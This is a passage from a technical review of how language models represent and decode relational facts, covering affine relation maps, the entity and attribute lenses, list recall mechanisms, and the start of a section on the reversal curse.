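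Causality was higher than faithfulness for nearly every relation. Even for CEOs, 31% of edits succeeded, although the map predicted only 6% of the model's answers. The edit is an easier test in some ways, because it starts from a real answer state for the target and only has to move the subject far enough in the right direction. The constant b cancels in the subtraction, so these results support the matrix but don't show whether the model uses b as a relation vector.

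### The attribute lens

The map can also extract facts from a hidden state when the model is about to output something else. Hernandez and colleagues' attribute lens applies an LRE to the state and then decodes the result as the logit lens does, which shows the answer to one chosen question. For example, while GPT-J processed "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports gave basketball and the lens for universities gave Princeton. Both are correct for Bradley, a former senator.

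The lens was tested on prompts designed to make GPT-J give a false answer. One type stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, then began the same sentence a third time. The other type stated the falsehood once and added the instruction "Repeat exactly". There were 11,891 prompts of each type, all about facts that GPT-J would otherwise have got right. The lens was applied to the last mention of the subject.

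| Prompt | True answer first: model | True answer first: lens | True answer in top three: model | True answer in top three: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

The map for capitals thus often still produces London from the hidden state at "England", even though the model goes on to answer "Oslo". This fits the three-step account of recall, in which enrichment happens at the subject regardless of what the model later outputs. But these prompts only get the model to copy a false statement. The lens cannot recover the true answer when a model answers wrongly because it never learned the fact.

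### Limits of the method

The scores count only the first token of an answer. The dataset's 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, so a map can be scored correct on many of them by predicting "University". OLMo-3-7B gave that token for 54 of 91 people. Rohweder and colleagues at first measured 100% faithfulness for the years in which US presidents were born or elected, because both the map and the model were producing a space. After they corrected this, the figures were 74% and 79%.

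Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They trained an input vector that prompts a model to write out a full name from a single hidden state. They then used 50 examples to fit an affine map from the states of landmarks to the states of their countries. In the small model Phi-2, the states produced by this map gave the correct country's exact name 74% of the time for facts that the model knew.

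Morand and colleagues also found that a single state often doesn't contain a whole name. From the state of a name's last token, Phi-2 could reproduce 64% of names, compared with 93% when it could also see the original text. Averaging the states of all the name's tokens made names easier to reproduce but the relation maps worse.

A model can also associate a name with something other than what the dataset's creators meant. Rohweder and colleagues mention the actor Rolf Thommessen, whose state led most strongly to a fragment of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for such cases. Such an error counts against the relation's map even though the problem lies with the subject.

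Hernandez and colleagues' results also apply only to facts that the model gets right, where agreeing with the model is the same as being correct. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as accuracy in predicting the object, which can differ from agreement with the model on facts the model gets wrong.

The filter also excludes subjects the model knows nothing about, even though an affine map gives an answer for any vector. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The models were more likely to make up an answer, rather than decline, when an affine map fitted the relation well on real facts, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, one answer placed the invented Tedoso Hall in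 the United States. Lu and colleagues suggest that a simple map makes a plausible answer easy to produce, but they didn't intervene on the models to test this.

Each LRE describes the model in one prompt context, because F changes with the wording. Faithfulness varied little with rewording, ranging from 84% to 87% across four ways of asking for a capital. But Hernandez and colleagues estimated a new map for each wording, so these scores show that each wording has a good map, not that one map works for all of them.

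Finally, an affine map may work even where an LRE does poorly. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) compared LREs with a linear probe trained directly on the model's answer probabilities, using questions about whole sentences, such as their tense or whether they were true. The probe closely matched the answers of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on tense, where the LREs failed, while the two methods gave similar results on truth. The probe's task was much easier than naming a CEO, since it trained on thousands of sentences and chose between two or three words.

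## Why some relations are linearly decodable and others are not

An affine map reproduces GPT-J's answer for 88% of capitals but only 6% of CEOs, even among facts that the model knows. Researchers have proposed four explanations:

- The maps extract broad properties, such as nationality, that many relations share.
- A linear map forms only if the subject and the answer appear together often enough in the training data.
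- The map works when the subject's hidden state already contains the answer before the model sees the question.
- Subject vectors store several answers side by side, in a form that a linear map can read.

### Maps that extract shared properties

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, by Miranda Anna Christ and colleagues, starts from the size of the matrices. Each relation's matrix in GPT-J is 4,096 by 4,096, so the matrices for 47 relations contain about 788 million numbers. If the relations had nothing in common, the matrices should be hard to compress much.

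Christ and colleagues trained one small network to produce the maps for all 47 relations. It reduces a vector for the relation to a few coordinates, which determine how to combine a set of small shared matrices. A network with 100 coordinates for the subject, 8 for the relation and 100 for the answer needs 4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) parameters to convert to and from GPT-J's vectors and 100 × 8 × 100 for the shared matrices, for a total of 931,968. Networks with under a million parameters scored higher than 47 separate LREs, which gave the true answer 41% of the time on average.

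The comparison favours the small network because it trained on many facts per relation, whereas each LRE used eight. The network did less well on new subjects. It matched or beat a baseline that always guesses the relation's most common answer on 34 of the 47 relations, and fell below it on 13. On an extended set of 79 relations, the network averaged 42% and the baseline 30%. The network beat the baseline on 49 of these relations, equalled it on 8 and fell below it on 22.

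Christ and colleagues applied each relation's LRE to the subjects of every other relation to find out what the maps have in common. The landmark-to-country and language-to-country maps were largely interchangeable. The occupation-to-gender map even did better on personal characteristics than the map estimated from those characteristics. Some matches had more to do with spelling than meaning. The map that gives a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "tallest" begins with the same token as "tall". Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties such as "country of X", whatever X is.

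The small network could also produce maps for relations missing from its training set, but only if the set contained a closely related one. It did much better on arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", averaging 96% on unseen ones, presumably because each lies between others it had seen.

However, shared properties can't fully explain why the maps work. Most of the original 47 maps did best on their own relation and poorly on others, yet the network compressed them better than separate compression did. The groups also didn't always match the expected concepts. Gender split into one group for names and another for roles, and relations about age formed no group. The gender maps' scores of around 65% on each other's subjects are less impressive than they look, because with two possible answers, always giving the more common one is right at least half the time. Capitals are the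 hardest case for this explanation, because the map works even though almost every country has a different capital.

### How often subject and answer appear together

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the training data. They estimated LREs for 24 factual relations in GPT-J and in two sizes of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. For OLMo, they searched about 2 trillion tokens and counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object. They also tested the models at eight points during training.

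The study measured linearity by causality, the success rate of edits calculated from the linear map. It used causality rather than faithfulness because faithfulness can be misleadingly high early in training, when a model gives nearly every subject the same answer. Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times that subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object alone.

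Average causality exceeded 0.9 above about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to tell. The stage of training mattered little. If a relation's facts were common enough, it usually had a good map by the first test, after 41 billion tokens.

A model can recall facts about a relation even when a linear map approximates that relation poorly. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but the linear map's causality score was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. The relation between companies and their CEOs could be a similar case, common enough for the model to learn but too rare for a linear map to form.

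The quality of a model's linear maps can also help predict how often an object's name occurs in its training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to do this using OLMo's maps. On GPT-J, its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a program that used only the model's accuracy and the probability of the right answer. Individual predictions could be far off. Princess Diana's name appears 27,094 times, but the program predicted 5,826 from the fact about Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact about Prince Harry's. It was barely better than the simpler program at predicting how often the subject and object appear together, which is the quantity that matters most for this explanation.

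Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3-7B. Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the number of documents containing both subject and object, and 0.57 with the number containing the object. This doesn't directly contradict the 0.82, because they measured faithfulness instead of causality, counted whole documents instead of shorter sequences, and included some relations that aren't factual. But their result suggests that frequency leaves much of the variation unexplained.

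Some of their other results support the frequency explanation. In their test on countries whose capital isn't the largest city, the map for capitals was right for 7 of the 9 countries from the standard dataset but only 5 of the 13 they added, which are rarer in text. Both groups involve the same relation, so a difference between relations can't explain the gap. Still, neither study changed the training data to see whether the maps improved, and countries may differ from companies in many ways besides how often people write about them.

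### What the subject's state already contains

Rohweder and colleagues argue that linearity depends mainly on the subject's representation. On their account, a map works if the answer is among the things the model readily associates with the subject, before any question. They tested this with a readout called the entity lens, which never sees the relation. To build one for countries, they put several reference countries into the prompt "… is known for" and calculated the Jacobian Jᵢ for each, with sᵢ as its hidden state. For a new country with state s, the lens gives

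lens(s) = mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The output layer turns this vector into a ranking of all tokens. Rohweder and colleagues looked up the rank of the token that the model gives when it answers the real question, and took the median over all subjects. The median rank was about 3 for cities and their countries, and about 30,000 for companies and their CEOs.

This ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when each type of subject was left out in turn. The word frequency of the answers predicted neither measure.

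The number of subjects that share an answer, which ranged from 1 for CEOs to 189 for the continents of landmarks, had a separate effect. Relations with many subjects per answer had higher faithfulness than the lens predicted. For example, few names are "known for" their gender, but the map for that relation has only two possible answers. The relations for fathers, mothers and CEOs had even lower faithfulness than the lens predicted. Adjusting for this effect raised the correlation between lens and faithfulness slightly, to 0.76.

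The result holds less well in other models. The table compares the entity lens with the ordinary logit lens, which also doesn't take the relation as input.

| Model | Correlation of entity lens with faithfulness | Correlation of logit lens with faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
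| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The entity lens has a positive correlation in all seven models, which supports the general idea, but it isn't always the best way to read the subject's state. The correlation is also sensitive to small changes. In Qwen3 8B, it was 0.34 until Rohweder and colleagues added a line break before the prompt. In OLMo, the scoring error that had given two relations about years a faithfulness of 100% would have reduced the correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

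The faithfulness scores also come from the same subjects that Rohweder and colleagues used to tune each map, so the correlation might differ on new subjects.

If the explanation is right, the lens should also predict which facts within a relation fit the map. It predicted them poorly, with a median correlation of 0.24 and a range from −0.40 to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous names and answers that share a first token, which are real problems in the dataset. For now, though, the evidence supports the explanation much better for differences between relations than for differences between facts within a relation.

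They also checked whether the lens shows what the model would write about a subject unprompted. They had the model write 90 tokens after each of two openings, such as "… is best known for", and looked for the answer in the text. Across 14 relations, the lens tended to put the correct answer in its top five more often when the answer appeared in the text for a larger share of subjects (correlation 0.57). The country appeared for 96% of cities, but the mother appeared for only 10% of people. Capitals appeared only 29% of the time, though the map for that relation is among the best. The subject's state may therefore contain an answer that the model doesn't usually write unprompted.

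### Exchanging the parts of two maps

In Rohweder and colleagues' recombination test, the constant b did the most to specify the relation. Combining the constant for capitals with the subject term βWs from the map for largest cities still produced 12 of 22 capitals. Using a subject term from the entity lens for the wrong country produced none, which shows that the term carries information about a particular country.

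Rohweder and colleagues then checked whether these results depended on the examples used to estimate each constant. They estimated each constant 500 times, each time from a random set of eight subjects not used in the test. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

| Source of the subject term | Capital (of 22) | Largest city (of 22) | Position in sport (of 24) | Sport (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
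| Same relation as the constant | 10.7 | 11.3 | 18.3 | 22.0 |
| Other relation in the pair | 9.7 | 9.3 | 17.3 | 20.4 |
| Neutral prompt, "… is known for" | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| None, constant only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

With a borrowed subject term, we lose only one or two answers on average. For sports, even the neutral prompt works almost as well as the real question, as we would expect if an athlete's state already contains the sport. For cities, we lose about half the answers with the neutral prompt, so the question must also help to extract the answer.

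The map's errors fit this account too. OLMo itself names the capitals of all 22 countries correctly, but the map gave Paris for both Morocco and the Ivory Coast, and Geneva for Switzerland. In these cases, the constant seems to have moved the output toward cities in general, and the subject term toward the wrong city.

One weakness of the test is that Rohweder and colleagues chose β = 3 after looking at an earlier version with the same athletes and 7 of the 22 countries. Another is that they had to use relations whose maps work reasonably well, so the test can't directly show what goes wrong with CEOs. They couldn't use currencies because that map recovered only 1 of 10.

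### How one vector can hold many answers

Ravfogel and colleagues explain how a subject's vector could contain the answers to many questions. They consider N subjects and R relations, where each relation gives every subject a different answer from the same set of N answers. This allows crossed facts such as Ana's and Ben's, which pure addition cannot represent.

Their construction gives each answer a code of 6 log₂N numbers, each either 1 or −1. With random codes of this length, it is possible to choose N of them so that the dot product of any two is at most 4.5 log₂N. The dot product of a code with itself is 6 log₂N, so the right answer always scores highest. A subject's vector is simply the codes for its R answers, placed end to end. One more coordinate holds the number of the relation, so the required dimension is

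d = 6R log₂N + 1

With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, d is 1,153. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96 dimensions, because each code needs six more numbers.

A small feed-forward network then erases every code except the one that the question asks for. For each number v in a code, it computes

max(0, v − g) − max(0, −v − g)

where g is 0 for the requested relation and at least 2 for all others. If g is 0, the result is v. If g is 2 or more, both terms are zero. The network doesn't need to know anything about the particular subject. For any one relation, it has the same effect as a matrix that keeps one block of the subject's vector and deletes the rest, which is why an LRE could describe it well.

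The facts still take up space, but in the subject vectors instead of the network. An older account treats the network's weights as an associative memory and allows subject vectors to be arbitrary. In the simplest version, each fact i has a key vector kᵢ of length 1 for the subject and relation, and a vector oᵢ for the answer. The memory is the matrix

W = Σ oᵢkᵢᵀ

Multiplying it by the key for fact j gives

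Wkⱼ = oⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ)oᵢ, with the sum over all i other than j

If the keys are nearly at right angles to each other, the sum is small and the right answer stands out. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with random subject vectors can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of parameters, whether those are in attention, the feed-forward network or both.

In this kind of memory, a new subject's vector contains no information about its answers, so a linear probe trained on other subjects would fail. An LRE might still work if the memory were a single matrix, because a Jacobian measures what the weights do. But a feed-forward memory is non-linear, so its Jacobian can differ for each subject. A model that looks up CEOs this way only after it processes the question could therefore recall them correctly without having a good LRE.

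Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see which method they would learn. When training could change the subject vectors, 128 dimensions were enough to store up to 16 relations perfectly, but with fixed random vectors, 16 relations required 512 dimensions. A linear readout from the learned vectors gave almost perfect answers for held-out subjects, while one from the fixed vectors did no better than chance.

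They then tested whether the rest of the network had learned to select answers or had memorised the facts. They froze it, made up new random facts, and calculated subject vectors that would make the old readouts give the new answers. The frozen network got many of the new facts right with no further training. The same procedure failed for networks trained with fixed subject vectors.

Networks with too few dimensions often gave the right subject's answer to a different question. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were of this kind. By chance, this would happen 0.37% of the time. The subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia produce similar errors.

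Because a single-layer model of random facts differs greatly from a real language model, Ravfogel and colleagues also probed five pretrained ones. For each of 42 relations, they trained an affine probe to predict the answer's unembedding vector from the subject's hidden state. They report that Hernandez and colleagues had found no linear encoding of these output vectors, but note that the earlier method used Jacobians from only a few examples. With far more examples, the probes reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films, each at its best layer. The probes did worse on the input vectors, reaching 0.44 for people, so later layers must make the answers easier to decode.

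The probes also worked on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that the models had already learned. They ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

This is good evidence that hidden states contain more linearly readable facts than the LRE results suggested. It doesn't show whether the models use those facts, because Ravfogel and colleagues intervened only in their small artificial networks. It also doesn't contradict the LRE's worst results, since the probes for people covered birthplace, occupation and similar attributes but not parents' names. Accuracy still varied widely between relations. In the two Llama models, the probes were right about 85% of the time for the languages a person speaks but only 30% to 35% for place of birth.

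### Variation between models and phrasings

Linear decodability can differ between models, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the relation alone. Valer and colleagues used linear probes and found large differences between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. When the task was to identify a sentence's language, the probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma. Llama was also much better at the task itself, with a score of 0.97 compared with 0.59.

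However, a relation can be linear even in a model that gets it wrong. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, it did slightly worse than always giving the most common label, yet the probe matched Llama's answers with a score of 0.88.

Language and tense were easy to read in early layers, while truth and subjectivity were easiest to read in the middle layers. The wording of the question sometimes mattered too. When the question about a sentence's language was written in Spanish or Italian instead of English or Chinese, the probe's score for Gemma fell by an average of 12.5 points. For Llama, only Italian had a clear effect, of 6.7 points. Changing the possible answers from "True" and "False" to "Yes" and "No" or "Valid" and "Invalid" had little effect on Llama but a large one on Gemma, especially in its early layers.

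*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that two models must share the same linear properties under certain conditions. Suppose the models give exactly the same next-word probabilities after every text, and their hidden states have the same number of dimensions. Suppose also that, in each model, the final hidden states span the whole space, and so do the differences between unembedding vectors. Let f(x) and h(x) be the two models' final hidden states after text x. Then f(x) = Mh(x), where M is an invertible matrix that is the same for every text.

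Now let s be a subject and sq the subject followed by a question. If the first model satisfies

f(sq) = Af(s) + a

then substituting Mh for f gives

h(sq) = M⁻¹AMh(s) + M⁻¹a

so the relation is affine in the second model too. Marconato and colleagues extend this to models with different dimensions, provided that the relation doesn't depend on parts of the hidden state that have no effect on the output. Those parts can differ freely between models.

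Under these conditions, linearity at the last layer depends only on the model's predictions, because the final state is a linear function of the log-odds of possible next words. The relation is affine if the log-odds of its answers after the question equal fixed weighted sums, plus constants, of the log-odds of next words when the prompt is only the subject. This fits the idea that linearity comes from patterns in the training text, since the model learns to predict that text.

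The theorem is consistent with the differences between Llama and Gemma because their predictions are far from identical. It also doesn't cover middle layers, where most LREs start, so two models with the same predictions could differ there.

### Which explanations are compatible

The explanations based on training data, the subject's state and the geometry of storage fit together well. If a subject and an answer often appear together in the training data, the model may learn to write the answer into the subject's hidden state. If the state stores different answers in separate directions, one matrix can extract the right answer for every subject. The entity lens would then detect the result without any information about the relation. Rohweder and colleagues also suggest a possible role for associative memory, in which early layers look up the subject's attributes in their weights and write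 them into its state.

A linear map can choose between two genders or among seven continents with little information about the subject, so relations with few answers are easier to decode. But a relation doesn't need few answers to be linearly decodable. In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial facts, every subject had its own answer and the relations had nothing in common, yet the learned vectors were linearly readable. This result also suggests that the maps for CEOs and mothers don't fail just because almost every subject has a different answer.

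The strongest version of the shared-property view conflicts with the recombination test. If maps could only extract broad properties, changing the constant shouldn't switch the output from a country's largest city to its capital. Cross-testing can easily miss the difference between these two relations, because the largest city is the capital in half of the 18 countries that both relations cover in the standard dataset. The maps probably extract something broad from the subject, such as its associated cities, and the constant then narrows the choice.

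Whether frequency causes linearity is still unclear. One test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them on many more sentences that mention companies together with their CEOs. If frequency is the cause, the CEO's name should move up the entity lens's ranking in that model, and an affine map should begin to work. If the model became more accurate at naming CEOs but the map still failed, the problem would lie in how the model stores such facts.

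## Relations with several correct answers

A language model should be able to name both Paris and Lyon as cities in France, even though no single offset leads from France to both. How well it does depends on whether the task is to name one French city, spread its probability over all of them, or list several without repeating any.

A model asked to name a French city can be correct by always answering "Paris". To spread its probability over several correct answers, it must also favour Lyon and Marseille in the same final state. When it writes a list, it must stop favouring Paris after writing "Paris", even though the subject and the relation have not changed.

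### One answer or a spread of answers

Language models seem to be better at naming one correct answer when a question has several. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers for *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. Questions on the same topic share a template, such as naming a person who won a certain award between two dates, and differ mainly in details like the range of years. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-70B.

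| Correct answers | Accuracy | Agreement between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

Accuracy probably rises partly because a vague guess is more likely to be right when the range of years is wider. Agreement falls because the model alternates between correct answers. It fell by 15.4 points in the 70-billion-parameter model but only 5.6 in the 8-billion one, which seems to have learned fewer of the answers. If a model had learned all six and gave each equally often, agreement would be about 17%, so even the larger model either gives some answers more often than others or hasn't learned them all.

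Measuring the probability of each answer is harder. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) points out that the probability of an answer's first token is only an upper bound on the probability of the whole answer. For example, a high probability for "San" could come from San Diego or San Jose.

### How a model writes a list

The most direct evidence about lists comes from Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor.

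| Dataset | Subjects | All three correct: Llama | All three correct: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities of a country | 168 | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 12.6% | 9.9% |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 14.6% | 11.0% |

Strict scoring and outdated reference lists explain some of the failures. For example, "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the reference gave only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". Yan and Jia analyzed only fully correct answer lists, of which there were at least 100 for each model and dataset.

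A model could produce such a list by retrieving a different answer at each step, reaching Shanghai only after it has written "Beijing". Or it could retrieve all the answers every time and suppress the ones already given. To test this, Yan and Jia took the attention and feed-forward outputs at the last position before each answer and passed them through the output layer, measuring how much each output raised or lowered the logits of the subject and the three answers.

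Both models retrieved all three answers, then suppressed the ones already given. In the middle layers, attention mainly promoted the subject's name, such as "China". From the middle layers onwards, the feed-forward networks promoted all three answers at every step, including those already in the list. Starting at about layer 28 of 32, attention and the feed-forward networks both suppressed the answers already given. In the last layers, both promoted the answers again, especially those not yet given.

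Yan and Jia then checked which parts of the prompt mattered. Using the method of Meng and colleagues, they added noise to either the subject tokens or the earlier answers and restored parts of the original computation. At the second answer, the most effective restorations raised the probability of the model's original answer by about 0.55 or more in both cases, so the earlier answers matter a great deal, as well as the subject.

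They built two tools to find out how the model uses these tokens. The first, Token Lens, keeps only the part of an attention head's weighted sum that comes from a chosen group of tokens, such as those of "China":

a = Σ pⱼvⱼ

Here pⱼ is the attention weight on token j and vⱼ is the vector the head reads from that token. Token Lens combines these partial sums from all the heads in a layer and passes the result through the output layer. This shows which words' scores the model raises or lowers by attending to "China".

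Feed-forward networks don't take input from other tokens directly, so the other tool, attention knockout, compares runs of the model with and without attention from the last position to chosen tokens. The second run sets those attention weights to zero in every layer. If the feed-forward networks promote "Shanghai" less in that run, they were using the chosen tokens to promote it.

| Tokens | Effect of attention to them | How feed-forward networks use them |
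|---|---|---|
| Subject | Raises the subject's name in the middle layers and the answers slightly; lowers the name from about layer 28 | To raise all three answers and, in late layers, lower the subject's name |
| Earlier answers | Lowers those answers in late layers | To lower those answers from about layer 27 and raise the new ones |
| Last token | Raises all three answers from about layer 28, the next one most | Without attention to it, they raise the answers more, apparently to compensate |

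Attention brings in the subject and marks the answers the model has already written. The feed-forward networks strengthen the suppression of those answers and account for most of the rise in the scores of correct answers. But "Beijing", once written, also helps raise the score of "Shanghai", so the subject isn't the only source of new answers.

Attention to the subject promoted correct answers more clearly when they were cities than when they were songs or films. Most of the recall for songs and films seems to happen in feed-forward networks at the last position, after the model has processed the question. If so, an affine map from the subject's state may work less well for them than for cities, but Yan and Jia didn't fit any such maps.

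Their claim that the model promotes all answers goes a little beyond the evidence, because they tracked only the three answers the model went on to write. They didn't check whether a fourth Chinese city rose too. They also used only one prompt wording per model and dataset, and they acknowledge that their methods can't clearly separate recalling an answer from amplifying one already recalled.

It's also uncertain whether promotion and suppression are separate processes. Attention heads that often promoted one of the tracked words also tended to suppress one often. However, Yan and Jia counted an output as promotion or suppression if it was more than one standard deviation above or below the layer's average, so a head with large outputs could easily do both often.

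### A set of answers instead of a point

This mechanism is compatible with addition. In the vocabulary of Paris (1, 0), Lyon (0, 1) and Tokyo (−1, −1), the final state (3, 3) favours both French cities equally. If attention adds (−2, 0) once the model has written "Paris", the state becomes (1, 3). The logits are then 1 for Paris, 3 for Lyon and −4 for Tokyo, which gives Lyon 88% of the probability.

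Subject and relation contribute (3, 3) both times. Their sum doesn't change when the model writes "Paris", so it can't produce the list alone, but adding a third vector that depends on the text so far is enough. Yan and Jia's results are therefore evidence against the idea that a relation vector leads to one object. The state after recall favours a set of answers, and a later step chooses among them.

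For a final state h, the words with a logit above a threshold t are those whose unembedding vectors u satisfy u · h > t. These vectors all lie on one side of a flat boundary, but they can be any distance apart. Some knowledge graph methods also replaced the target point with a region. *Query2box* (2020) represents a query as a box that contains its answers. *BoxE* (2020) points out that, for single facts, this amounts to translation with a box of correct answers.

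A single vector still can't favour every possible set of answers. In *Beyond Single Embeddings*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this limit in retrievers, programs that turn a question into a vector and look for documents with similar vectors. They tested four retrievers on questions whose answers came from several documents. All four did worse when those documents' vectors were further apart, even among questions with similar numbers of answers.

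Chen and colleagues then trained a retriever on artificial data in which each input vector had five target vectors, produced by five fixed transformations. With one output vector, the retriever placed all five targets in its top ten at most 20% of the time, and it never did so when the transformations were linear. Two pairs of the linear transformations were negatives of each other, and no single vector can score both a target and its negative highly. A version that produced several vectors in turn found all five targets every time. On two sets of real questions, its relative advantage over a single vector was much smaller, at 4% and 21%.

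A language model is partly protected from this problem because it learns its unembedding vectors during training, whereas Chen and colleagues kept the document vectors fixed. It also computes a new final state for each answer when it writes a list.

### What the usual tests leave out

Most experiments on relation vectors and affine maps provide little evidence about one-to-many relations, because their datasets list only one object per subject. If a dataset lists only Paris as a city in France, a map that ranks Lyon first is marked wrong, while ranking Tokyo above Lyon goes unpenalized as long as Paris comes first.

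The faithfulness measure of Hernandez and colleagues has the same limit, since it compares only the map's top token with the model's. Merullo and colleagues included many-to-many relations in their appendix on cardinality, but they also tracked only the top token. A better test would check whether an affine map ranks all of a country's cities above other cities.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) lists one-to-many queries among those its experiments on storing facts didn't cover. A competition described in *LLM2KB* (2023) allowed a subject to have no object, one or several, unlike the earlier LAMA benchmark.

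The datasets contain many-to-one relations, such as athletes who play the same sport or landmarks in the same country. Affine maps often do well on these, and Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness tends to be higher when subjects share answers. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* similarly finds that the range of a relation's possible objects predicts how well probes perform. But success in mapping athletes to sports doesn't show whether a map from sports to athletes would work.

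### Do errors grow with the number of answers?

Models are still much worse at giving complete lists than single facts. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions with 3 to 10 answers each, using an F1 score, which is high only if a list contains most of the right answers and few wrong ones. GPT-5.4 had the best score without extended reasoning, 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7% with reasoning in April 2026.

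The number of answers had little effect on scores, which were typically only 1 to 3 points higher for lists of three than for longer lists and fairly stable between four and eight items. Longer lists may still be complete less often. If a model has an independent 80% chance of recalling each item, it completes a list of three 51% of the time and a list of eight 17% of the time.

*The Canonical Order Problem* (Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) covered much longer lists, from the 6 Nobel Prize categories to 267 popes, and varied how the list began. The table gives F1 scores for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

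| Items already in the list | 12B: under 15 answers | 12B: 15–50 | 12B: over 50 | 27B: under 15 answers | 27B: 15–50 | 27B: over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 89.7% | 80.9% | 86.4% | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| First in the usual order | 92.2% | 87.4% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| Several in random order | 84.7% | 73.9% | 48.2% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 57.5% |

Without a prompt to start the list, the 27-billion-parameter model did almost as well on the longest lists as on the shortest, while the 4-billion model fell from 78.7% to 50.2%. But the order of the items mattered greatly for models of every size. On the longest lists, the 12-billion model scored 34 points lower when given several items in random order than when given one item in its usual place. The subject, relation and correct answers were the same in both cases, so the positions of their vectors can't explain the difference.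 Schrader and colleagues suspect that models learn such sets from text that nearly always lists them in the same order.

The logit lens supports this. When the 12-billion-parameter model began a list of planets with Mercury, the other seven started moving towards the top of the ranking at about layer 20 of 48, and later layers sorted them. Schrader and colleagues tracked every remaining planet, which helps fill the gap in Yan and Jia's evidence. In a list of Formula 1 champions, three drivers ranked high early on, during recall, but they never came first in the later selection and the model left them out.

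Models often omit correct answers in other settings too. In *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), models answering multiple-choice questions about genes missed correct options more often than they chose wrong ones when several options were right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that far fewer facts go unstored in larger models, but that even the best models still fail to recall facts they have stored. Training can help. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), models trained to give several answers did much better than single-answer models that were only prompted to do so.

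Little evidence suggests that geometry causes the errors on long lists. Zucchet and colleagues' construction arranges the unembedding vectors so that 534 dimensions are enough to favour any 267 words equally, and these models' hidden states have more dimensions than that. A more likely cause is that the facts are rare in the training data. Every model that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared did better on questions about fixed historical facts than on questions restricted to certain years, and models did worst on questions about Africa and Asia. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, so it could write the list once it had the facts.

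However, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran didn't count how often each fact occurs in training data. Long lists also tend to include more obscure items, such as early popes, so length and rarity are hard to separate. Zucchet and colleagues found larger errors when there were more plausible continuations, even at similar frequency, so rarity is probably not the whole explanation.

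## Symmetric and inverse relations

Translational embeddings can represent a symmetric relation only with a zero vector. Language models have a different problem, which researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. Both problems involve swapping subject and object, but a system can have either without the other.

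### Why neither failure implies the other

TransE fails on symmetric relations but does not have the reversal curse. It answers the reverse question by subtracting the relation vector, so it only has to learn each fact in one direction.

A language model can have the opposite pattern, even if it recalls facts purely by addition. Take the earlier example of the Curies, in which the four coordinates are the logits of Marie, Pierre, Warsaw and Paris, but change Pierre's subject vector:

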